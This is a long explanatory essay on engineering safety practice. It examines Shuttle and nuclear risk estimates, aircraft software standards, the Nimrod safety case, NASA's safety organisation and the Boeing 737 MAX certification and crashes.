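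The managers' figure conflicted with evidence available at the time. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early design errors and thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two solid boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure. NASA officials replied that those rockets had been unmanned, and that on a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

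The Shuttle's own record could not support them either. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*'s last flight, and by the 3/T rule this showed only that the risk per flight was unlikely to be above about 1 in 8. Supporting an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. With a constant risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about 39 percent, so the engineers' estimate fits the overall record. But two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and they are statistically compatible with anything from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

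The risk changed over time, however. Near the end of the programme, NASA used its latest PRA to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found no appreciable improvement during the first 25 flights. The large improvements came only after accidents had revealed the main dangers. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the risk also increased, by about 80 percent, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to strike the spacecraft.

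The recalculated figures vary. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's result for the first flight as 1 in 12. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a February 2011 newspaper report that gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Hamlin presented her paper seven months after that report, so NASA may have revised the model in between. On the newspaper's figures, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was about 7 percent, so either the early crews were lucky or the recalculated risks are somewhat too high.

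Hindsight could explain some of the model's pessimism, because the analysts knew which dangers had turned out to be fatal. To see what a careful PRA could have found in 1986, Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. The estimated risk before *Challenger*'s last flight fell to about a fifth of its previous value, or roughly 1 in 50. A good PRA would therefore have underestimated the risk, but by far less than the managers' figure did.

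Both of those numbers come from the same model. Unmanned rockets provide a more direct check because they failed often, in 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999. From these records, the same researchers estimate that the initial risk of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were developed in great haste, was about ten times the risk from known causes. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas. It was about one for Delta, because its designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor. An estimate for a new design developed in a hurry therefore needs a much larger margin than one for a modest revision.

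### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first detailed PRA of the modern kind, put the frequency of core melting in American commercial reactors at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. By 2014, the world's commercial reactors had operated for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents with melted cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. How far the prediction missed depends on what one counts:

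| What is counted | Observed frequency per reactor-year | Multiple of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Five melted reactors in 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| The first two accidents, in the first 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Fukushima alone, in 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

The count of five includes all three reactors that melted at Fukushima. Counting each reactor is natural when calculating a frequency per reactor, but these three meltdowns were not independent, since one tsunami disabled cooling at all three reactors. Benjamin and colleagues use the first 4,000 reactor-years to argue that the early risk was higher. This probably exaggerates the difference, because a period chosen to include two early accidents will tend to show a high rate.

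They count only Fukushima when testing how well the study estimated the dangers it covered. They exclude Three Mile Island because the study had not allowed for the inadequate instruments there, and Chernobyl because the operators' actions were outside the scope of risk analyses at the time. The close match suggests that the arithmetic was reasonable for known risks, although it rests on a single accident, and some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too. A regulator who wants to know how often reactor cores melt still has to count all three accidents.

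Others would exclude Chernobyl because the study dealt with American reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different. That would leave two accidents, or one if Japan were also excluded. Even if the prediction had been right for every reactor in the world, there would still have been about a 4 percent chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The record is evidence that the study was too optimistic, but we can't tell from it precisely by how much.

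### Ranking weaknesses and justifying decisions

Defenders of PRA often say its main use is comparing risks within a design. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the output as a "quantification and prioritization of issues". If all the estimates are too low by the same factor, their order is still correct. Shuttle managers used PRA to evaluate proposed upgrades and later to support decisions about flights, including one to the Hubble Space Telescope, according to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*.

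But errors are rarely uniform. In the aircraft example, assuming independence made the circuit look 100 times as dangerous as the pair of sensors. With common-cause failures included, the sensors are five times as dangerous as the circuit, so engineers who assumed independence would have started with the wrong part. When Benjamin and colleagues removed the hindsight from NASA's Shuttle model, they lowered the entries for booster failure and debris strikes, which had destroyed *Challenger* and *Columbia*. An analyst without that hindsight would probably have ranked both dangers too low.

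Estimates can also be much too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated a less than 5 percent chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. Six of the seven landing attempts succeeded, and all the astronauts on them returned safely. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that this experience strengthened NASA's preference for working without numerical risk analysis.

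A reassuring number can do more harm than an alarming one, because people may accept a danger they would otherwise correct. On an earlier Shuttle flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood the erosion, and it could be worse on the next flight.

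Leveson describes a similar error before the launch of a Titan rocket in 1999. Analysts considered only problems from previous launches and rated mistakes in producing a software constant as low risk because none had caused trouble before. Such a mistake then contributed to the loss of an $800 million satellite, which the rocket left in a useless orbit.

Some engineers therefore reject probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini report in their 2011 article that practitioners they respect call such numbers "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who recommends a different way of checking a system still has to argue that it would lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. They also think a calculation is useful when it shows how little reason there is for confidence. The Shuttle supports them on this point, since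 its managers remained unrealistically confident because they dismissed the rocket failures that the safety officer had counted.

However, there is little point in estimating the probability of a fault that is easy to correct. Leveson argues that if engineers at the English chemical plant had foreseen the overheating, they would simply have changed the order of the valves. Estimates are more useful for dangers that remain after such corrections, but only if someone acts on the estimates. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018, US regulators estimated that more crashes would follow without a fix, yet they let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

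## Standards, certification and safety cases

Regulators can't watch an aircraft's software run for a billion hours before they approve it, so they rely largely on how its developers built and checked it. A safety standard is an agreed document that states what developers must do or show before regulators or customers accept a system. Aircraft software has a demanding standard, DO-178C, and a very good safety record, but it is much less clear that the standard produced the record.

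### From hazard analysis to permission to fly

Certification starts with the aircraft rather than its software. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the example of a fire in the cargo hold. Engineers can reduce this hazard with an automatic system that detects fires and puts them out, but then they have to ask what happens if that system fails or goes off for no reason. The worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft determines the level of the system's software, from A to E. Rushby and colleagues give the number of objectives that developers must meet at each level:

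| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in a billion hours | 71 |
| B | Safety margins shrink so much that the crew may not cope | 1 in 10 million hours | 69 |
| C | Major, but less severe | 1 in 100,000 hours | 62 |
| D | Minor | Not as strict | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | None |

One explanation for the figure of one in a billion hours is based on the record of earlier airliners. They had about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. If an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each one's share of that rate is one per billion hours.

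An objective is a task or property for which developers must provide evidence. For example, they must review the software's requirements and show that these satisfy the safety requirements of the surrounding system. Developers can choose their own methods, but people outside the development team must do some of the checks. In the United States, engineers approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but employed by the manufacturers do much of the assessment, reviewing the evidence at several stages of the project.

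The FAA approves software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because many hazards come from interactions between systems. During one takeoff, false signals that the thrust reversers had unlocked led to the retraction of the slats, which give the wing extra lift at low speed.

Rushby notes that the tolerable failure rates are probabilities, but the objectives concern whether the software is correct, so it isn't obvious why two extra objectives should make level A software a hundred times less likely to fail than level B software. Rushby and colleagues theorize that the extra work makes assessors more confident that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Assessors don't expect the final checks to find any such faults, and finding one would give them reason to doubt the whole development.

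### Correct software can be unsafe

DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements and leaves hazard analysis to other documents. The train doors from the discussion of hazard analysis show what this can miss. At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, a rule called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the requirement is to open the doors when the train has stopped and is at a platform. Three tests are enough:

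- The train has stopped at a platform, and the doors open.
- The train is moving past a platform, and the doors stay shut.
- The train has stopped away from a platform, and the doors stay shut.

A program that passes all three tests has full coverage but would still trap passengers in a smoke-filled carriage forty metres short of the platform. The testers derived their tests from the requirements, none of which covered emergencies.

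Real failures often follow this pattern. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, cites an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw, where the software correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that flawed requirements caused essentially all flight software failures, and programming errors caused none. This is partly a success for DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard, since developers who followed it seem to have caught the coding mistakes that mattered. It also suggests that more checks of the same kind would prevent few accidents.

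The automotive standard ISO 26262 has many similar requirements for checking software, but it covers more of the problem because it also includes a process for assessing hazards and risks. However, Graydon and Holloway explain in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that this process is limited to failures of individual electrical and electronic items. Engineers can use the standard to design and build electronic stability control, for example, but the standard doesn't cover the decision whether to fit the system at all, which might affect safety more.

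Graydon and Holloway also describe a car radio that gets louder as the car speeds up. The radio needs a data link to the engine's computer, and an attacker might use that link to reach the brakes even if the radio and the engine computer both meet their specifications.

### What it would mean for a standard to work

Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, argued in 2015 that little is known about whether software safety standards work. If developers rely on a standard without knowing this, they are in effect running an experiment on the people who use their systems. The experiment is also unplanned, because nobody has arranged to collect the data that would show the result. Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things when they call a standard effective. A workshop that the two researchers organised in 2014 produced four main candidates:

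| How a standard might work | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| It limits uncertainty about the software, because each check can catch faults that the others missed | Nobody knows enough to say whether any standard achieves this |
| It helps developers avoid or catch particular mistakes known from the past | New technology brings new mistakes |
| It raises competence, by teaching good practice or by keeping out unskilled companies | The best teams might build equally safe software without it |
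| It gives certifiers leverage to demand a safer design or refuse approval | The result depends on the certifiers' own judgement |

A standard could improve safety in one way but not in another. Aviation standards could make flying safer by keeping incompetent companies out, even if the required paperwork taught good engineers nothing. In that case, a country that copied the documents without the enforcement would gain very little.

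Supporters of standards often point to aviation's safety record. Graydon and Holloway object that the standard might not be the cause, since careful developers might both follow it and build safe aircraft. They add that nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety. Serious accidents are rare. The standard has also changed over the years, and there are stories of lenient assessors, so two companies that both claim to comply may have done very different work.

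Certified aircraft software nevertheless has an impressive safety record. Daniels wrote in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers to a software failure. Crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground used to account for half of all aviation fatalities, and Rushby reports that computerised terrain warnings have also largely eliminated these. A standard strict enough to delay such a system by several years could cause more deaths than it prevented.

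Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software, acting on false sensor readings, repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software did what Boeing had specified, so a count of programming errors alone could still show a clean record. Such a count leaves out dangerous requirements, which cause most problems with flight software.

Rushby thinks DO-178B probably deserves some of the credit for the earlier record, alongside aviation's thorough investigations and gradual design changes. He also credits the few experienced companies that build most of the systems, but when he wrote, manufacturers were already outsourcing software to companies with no tradition of safety work. If the standard works by itself, software from those companies should be about as safe as the rest. Testing this would require internal data that companies do not publish.

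Rushby also estimates how much confidence compliance with the standard justifies. The probability that software fails is at most the probability that it has a dangerous fault, multiplied by the probability that faulty software fails. He suggests, based on incidents so far, that recent software may fail at least once every 10 million hours. Testing of complete aircraft plausibly keeps the probability that faulty software fails below 1 in 1,000. That leaves about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a level A program has a dangerous fault, whereas a naive reading of the crash record would suggest 1 in a billion.

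Even a 1 in 10,000 chance that a program is faulty may be too optimistic an estimate. At that rate, there would be only about a 10 percent chance that any of 1,000 programs was faulty, yet Rushby cites several incidents that involved software. The comparison is uncertain because some of that software may have been below level A and nobody has published a count of the programs in use.

### Attempts to measure the effect

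In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) found no evidence that any of the more than 250 software engineering standards they had come across met their criteria for effectiveness. They were more concerned that most standards were written in a way that made it impossible to determine whether they were effective. Most requirements dealt with how developers should work, and very few with measurable properties of the finished software. Many standards also recommended techniques that nobody had shown to be useful.

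Andy German's 2003 article in CrossTalk, a US defence software journal, gives one of the few numerical comparisons. Analysts used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to count anomalies in military aircraft software. They found no significant difference between level A and level B software. Anomaly counts differed much more between programming languages. Software in C averaged 26 to 167 anomalies per thousand lines, depending on the program, while Ada averaged 25 and SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, averaged 4. Only about 1 percent of the anomalies had implications for safety.

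Daniels, who had led one of the teams of analysts, rejects German's conclusion about the standard. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2019) explains that most of the code had not yet been through the checks that DO-178B requires, and that the anomalies included spelling mistakes in documents. If he remembers correctly, the figures describe mostly unfinished software and can't show how well the checks work. He was writing from memory more than twenty years after the analysis, and in his 2014 paper he had quoted German's result without objection. Still, he had done the work himself, and he gives a specific reason for distrusting the comparison.

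Even with finished code, comparing levels A and B would have revealed little about the standard as a whole. DO-178B had 66 objectives for level A and 65 for level B, and the extra one was the coverage rule illustrated above with the train doors. A null result would have cast doubt only on that rule.

The ranking of languages is more credible, and Daniels accepts it, but he notes that the data included only one SPARK program. That program's low anomaly rate might reflect the skill of its programmers as much as the language.

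Daniels's account also gives some evidence that certifiers have leverage. The worst program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never built safety-critical software before and had given the job to a single contractor. The FAA-approved engineer rejected the program, and the aircraft's manufacturer bought a replacement elsewhere. This is only one case, but the certification system kept bad software off an aircraft, regardless of how much the individual objectives contributed.

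Daniels has proposed a cleaner experiment. One team would take an existing open-source program and check it to level D, while another checked it to level C and then did the extra work for levels B and A. Researchers would record how many defects each stage uncovered for the effort spent. The results would help identify objectives that take a lot of effort but uncover few defects. However, the experiment would need more than two teams, for the same reason that comparisons of hazard-analysis methods do, and it would not show whether the requirements were safe.

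McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to link standards to accident rates. He proposes testing whether a standard's stricter levels leave less uncertainty about the software, first through expert reviews and then, if those look promising, through experiments and company data. He suspects that some standards, including a European one for railway software, would fail. Passing this test would not show that a standard prevents accidents, though a standard that failed it would be hard to defend.

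### The structure of a safety case

The committee behind DO-178C explained some of its objectives briefly but never published an overall argument for them, which makes the standard risky to modernise. For example, the coverage rule's obvious purpose is to make testing thorough, but because testers have to derive their tests from the requirements, it also forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. If a new technique that tests just as thoroughly replaced the rule, both benefits could be lost without anyone noticing.

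A safety case is a structured argument, written by a system's developers and backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The approach developed in response to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Some standards, including ISO 26262, now require a safety case.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses a pump that gives patients insulin as an example. With some invented evidence added, part of its safety case might look like this:

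- **Claim:** The pump is adequately safe for routine use. The developers define "routine use" by the treatment guidelines, and "adequately safe" as having reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- **Argument:** The pump has three known hazards: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. If the developers have reduced the risk from each one far enough, the pump is adequately safe.
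- **Evidence:** To prevent dangerously low blood sugar, a limiter stops the flow at a maximum dose. It worked in all of 10,000 tests.

A critic could offer a *rebuttal* of this case, such as a hospital's report of a pump that exceeded the limit, which would contradict the claim that the limiter works. A critic could also *undercut* the argument by pointing out that the testers set the limit for adults, although children will use the pump too. This doesn't show that the pump is dangerous, but it means the 10,000 tests no longer give much reason to think it safe for a child. The critic could also ask whether the list of three hazards is complete.

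Developers can fit a safety case to an unusual system, for which a general standard may require too much work in some places and too little in others. But a standard draws on the experience of many companies, while a safety case may depend on the judgement of a few people who want their system approved.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The design and later modifications had created this danger decades earlier.

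The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official findings quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave had the benefit of hindsight, but the clues were not subtle, because fuel and a very hot pipe were close together in a compartment with no means of putting out a fire.

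*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod at its home base had no part in its safety case, and very few knew it existed. The safety case left 40 percent of the risks unresolved or not properly mitigated, including the fatal one, yet officials signed it off as complete during a slide presentation.

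Many of the people involved in the Nimrod safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That record had become weak evidence because the Air Force was flying its Nimrods more heavily, refuelling them in the air, and repeatedly postponing their retirement as maintenance problems grew.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Earlier, the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard much the same criticisms of railway safety cases, including that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

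### Whether independent challenge helps

Leveson objects to safety cases mainly because they encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Hawkins takes the objection seriously but thinks a better process can counter the bias. In his method, developers stop after each step of the argument and look for rebuttals and undercutting evidence before they continue. Independent reviewers then examine the argument, and the developers revise it when the system or its use changes.

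The Nimrod is a problem for this reply because its safety case had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, and the inquiry gave QinetiQ a share of the blame. An outside reviewer is therefore not enough, at least if the reviewer accepts the same assumption as everyone else. Hawkins's method would have required people to look for reasons why the aircraft might be unsafe, which is a more specific task than giving advice. But his insulin pump example illustrates the method without testing it, and he describes current practice as "mixed".

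Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but he recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would not start by assuming the system was safe. He also wanted the armed services to write them in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers. This still allows independent challenge if outsiders then try to find flaws in the argument. In the Nimrod programme, by contrast, the manufacturer wrote much of the argument and the crews had no chance to object.

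Criticism of safety cases relies heavily on the Nimrod failure. In *Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson complains that Leveson gives it too much weight compared with the work of people who have found benefits. He agrees with her that there is no rigorous evidence on whether safety cases work. An inquiry after a crash will examine the safety case that failed, but a safety case that prevented a crash by leading engineers to move a fuel pipe may never attract attention.

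Researchers could test directly whether challenging a safety case helps reviewers find flaws. They could plant flaws in safety cases, as they plant defects in programs to study code inspection, then ask some reviewers to judge whether the argument complies with a standard and others to find reasons why the system is unsafe. If the second group found no more of the planted flaws than the first, Hawkins's reply to Leveson would look much weaker.

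The Ministry of Defence kept safety cases after the inquiry without waiting for such evidence, and set up the Military Aviation Authority. DE&S, the ministry's procurement organisation, says the authority regulates military flying independently.

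## Separate safety staff and their authority

An organisation can employ safety specialists and still ignore them, as the staff did at the Atlas silo that burned. To prevent an accident, someone has to know the system well enough to notice the danger, feel free to object, and either have the power to stop the work or persuade someone who does. This depends partly on where the safety staff work:

| Where they work | What they know | Whom they answer to | Whether they can stop work |
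|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the design team | The design in detail, including recent changes | The manager responsible for cost and schedule | Only if that manager agrees |
| A separate department | What designers tell them and what they have the staff to check | The head of the organisation, if the department has its own budget | Yes, if the organisation's leaders have given them that power |
| An outside authority | What the organisation submits and what inspectors find | A government or another outside body | Usually, by refusing or withdrawing approval |

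These arrangements can look stronger on an organisation chart than they are in practice. In 2003 NASA had safety staff in its programmes, a safety office at headquarters, and an outside panel that Congress had created after the fatal fire of 1967, with power only to advise.

### NASA's safety organisation

In January 2003, foam insulation from the Space Shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank hit the shuttle's wing during launch. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

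The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, because the commission on *Challenger* had called for one in 1986. The commission wanted a headquarters safety office that had direct authority across the agency and was independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA set up the office within months but didn't give its head direct authority, and safety staff at its space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they reviewed. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and later reviewers repeated that NASA's safety staff were not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed for a launch, so that it could block any launch.

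By the time of the accident, the Shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from each centre. Experts who objected too often risked losing their funding. The programme manager had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at important safety reviews, and NASA expected him to assess his own activities independently.

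After the foam strike, engineers asked for pictures of the damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. To estimate the damage, they used a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the piece that hit. The analysts who ran it were new to the job, and the safety staff did not challenge them. The Board describes the safety staff in the main meetings as "largely silent". It attributes this silence to their lack of resources and expertise independent of the programme.

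More independence alone might not have helped. The Board found that system safety engineers were also separated from mainstream engineering and had too little power to influence the design. From 2001, the programme no longer required Boeing to analyse hazards to the Shuttle as a whole, only those within each subsystem. NASA kept a list of 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers, which allow an item to fly without a redesign, for 3,233 of them. More than a third of these waivers had gone ten years without a review.

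The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the engineering requirements, be the only body able to waive them, and verify independently that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Navy's submarine programme already had a similar arrangement, in which project managers could not relax a safety requirement on their own. The Board expected people inside NASA to resist the changes.

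The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for the diagnosis. The Board took its models from organisations with good records, which leaves out any with the same structure but bad records. It is also unclear whether bolder safety staff would have saved *Columbia*'s crew. Managers said nothing could have been done, although they had not studied the question.

### The Boeing 737 MAX before the first crash

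Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX with little extra training, but the MAX's larger engines made it handle differently when the nose was high. Boeing's engineers added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one false reading was enough to activate it.

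Boeing relied on pilots as a backup. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that FAA guidance assumed pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and react within four seconds. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA. The programme's chief engineer told investigators that he learned of the test only in 2020.

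The designers thus made the operator the first safeguard, whereas the Minuteman contracts had ranked the operator last. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed, so most MAX pilots did not know that the software existed.

Boeing changed the design of MCAS during flight tests, but its engineers did not repeat their earlier analysis of single and multiple failures for the new version. They had recognised that one sensor could send false data but had left this case out of the analysis on the basis of "engineering judgment". They also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one. In a June 2016 email, a Boeing employee reported seeing no safety problem, except that a pilot might fight MCAS until the stabiliser was badly out of position. The Lion Air pilots later faced this situation.

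Safety engineering failed at this stage because the hazard was already known, but the analysts either left it out or relied on an assumption that a simulator test had contradicted. A fault tree for "the stabiliser forces the nose down" would have shown that the failure of a single sensor could cause this event, with only the pilot's reaction to prevent it.

Outside review did not make up for this, partly because Boeing employees did much of it on the FAA's behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The vice-president in charge of safety at Boeing's airliner division also led the unit that did the delegated work. Delegation does not always fail, since an FAA-approved engineer rejected the badly written program that Daniels describes. But that program came from an outside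 supplier, while an objection to MCAS could have delayed the employer's own best-selling aircraft. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the main factors behind the crashes.

Democratic staff wrote the Committee's report, and its harsher judgements may partly reflect their politics. But the omissions in the failure analysis can be seen in Boeing's own presentation to the FAA.

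### Between the two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in a spare cockpit seat, realised what was happening and told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or that the crew had switched off its power.

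The aircraft's next crew needed to know about this near miss. They took off the following morning with the same sensor. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive instructing pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was clearly insufficient. The signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and the directive required no training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information. On 27 November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots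 that a software fix might take about six weeks.

The FAA finished a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. It let the MAX keep flying, although it estimated that without changes a fleet of 4,800 would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) quotes the Committee's chairman as saying that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

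The same estimate can look alarming over 45 years and tolerable over a few weeks. It averages about one crash every three years. If a tenth of the planned fleet was already in service, the average would be roughly one crash in 30 years, or about a 1 percent chance of a crash in the next 14 weeks. Officials who trusted the estimate and expected Boeing's correction soon could have considered that risk acceptable.

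But they had good reason to distrust the analysis. The first crash had come only 17 months after the MAX entered service, with a fleet far smaller than 4,800. The analysis probably understated the danger, although an FAA representative later argued in the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'* that such analyses often overstate it. On 10 March 2019, 14 weeks after the analysis, a false sensor reading on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX triggered MCAS four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX only after this crash.

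Learning from accidents failed first because the Lion Air captain left the most important fact out of the log. It failed again after the crash, when Boeing and the FAA quickly suspected MCAS but issued an instruction to pilots and left the dangerous design in service.

Blaming the pilots made this response easier to defend. Boeing directed attention to them, and an FAA official told the Committee that the design philosophy had always relied on pilot intervention. Pilots' actions did matter, since the crew on 28 October had saved the same aircraft from the same fault, but that crew had a third person in the cockpit with time to think. Both Lion Air pilots who died had more than 4,200 hours on 737s, and the threat of punishment could not have taught them about a system missing from their manual. Blame also put little pressure on Boeing, because both Boeing and the FAA concluded after the first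 crash that the company had complied with the rules.

### Safety work that leaves operations unchanged

In a presentation to the FAA on 17 December 2018, Boeing listed several omissions in the assessment of MCAS and concluded that none was a process violation. The engineers had done the required safety work, but the aircraft was still unsafe.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, separate activities whose purpose is to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly "a performance", although it may also prevent injuries. In their model, according to the critical blog post *smoke screen safety*, it takes four forms:

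- Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety.
- Demonstrated safety work proves to outsiders that the organisation is safe.
- Administrative safety work sets rules and checks that people follow them.
- Physical safety work changes the workplace itself.

Only physical safety work directly changes the conditions people work in. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), an observational study, found that safety professionals concentrated on the other three forms and had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organisations. Many could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and managers' objectives took priority over their advice when the two conflicted.

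This fits the MAX and Shuttle cases well, but the argument is a model and the ethnography did not measure accident rates. The two papers also concern safety professionals in general, many of whom do not analyse aircraft designs. Paperwork can change operations indirectly if a regulator refuses approval because of it. *Smoke screen safety* rejects the whole classification and argues that safety consists of helping people deal with risk.

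Managers can apply Rae and Provan's distinction by sampling completed safety tasks and asking what designers or operators did differently as a result. For example, crews stopped flying certain missions after the safety engineer on the PAVE LOW helicopter reported the radar fault. If almost every task in the sample produced only a signed document, hiring more people to do the same tasks would probably not reduce accidents.

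### Staffing and accident rates

Comparing safety staffing with accident rates could easily mislead, because dangerous plants need more safety staff and companies often hire safety staff after an accident. Researchers might therefore find that companies with more safety staff have more accidents, even if the staff prevent many.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that launches verified by the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. This comparison concerns the authority of safety staff more than their number. The corporation, a non-profit that supports the US Air Force, independently checks rockets from design to launch and sends the Air Force a formal letter when it has verified that one is ready. It is free of the launch programme's schedule and cost pressures.

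The Board attributes the lower rate to the verification, but the figures come from the Aerospace Corporation's own briefing and do not account for other differences. The Air Force may have used more mature rockets or spent more on each one. About 90 launches in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap this large, so chance would then be less of a concern than confounding. A better study would compare launches of the same type of rocket with and without independent verification, counting each rocket's early flights separately.

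### Knowledge and the power to object

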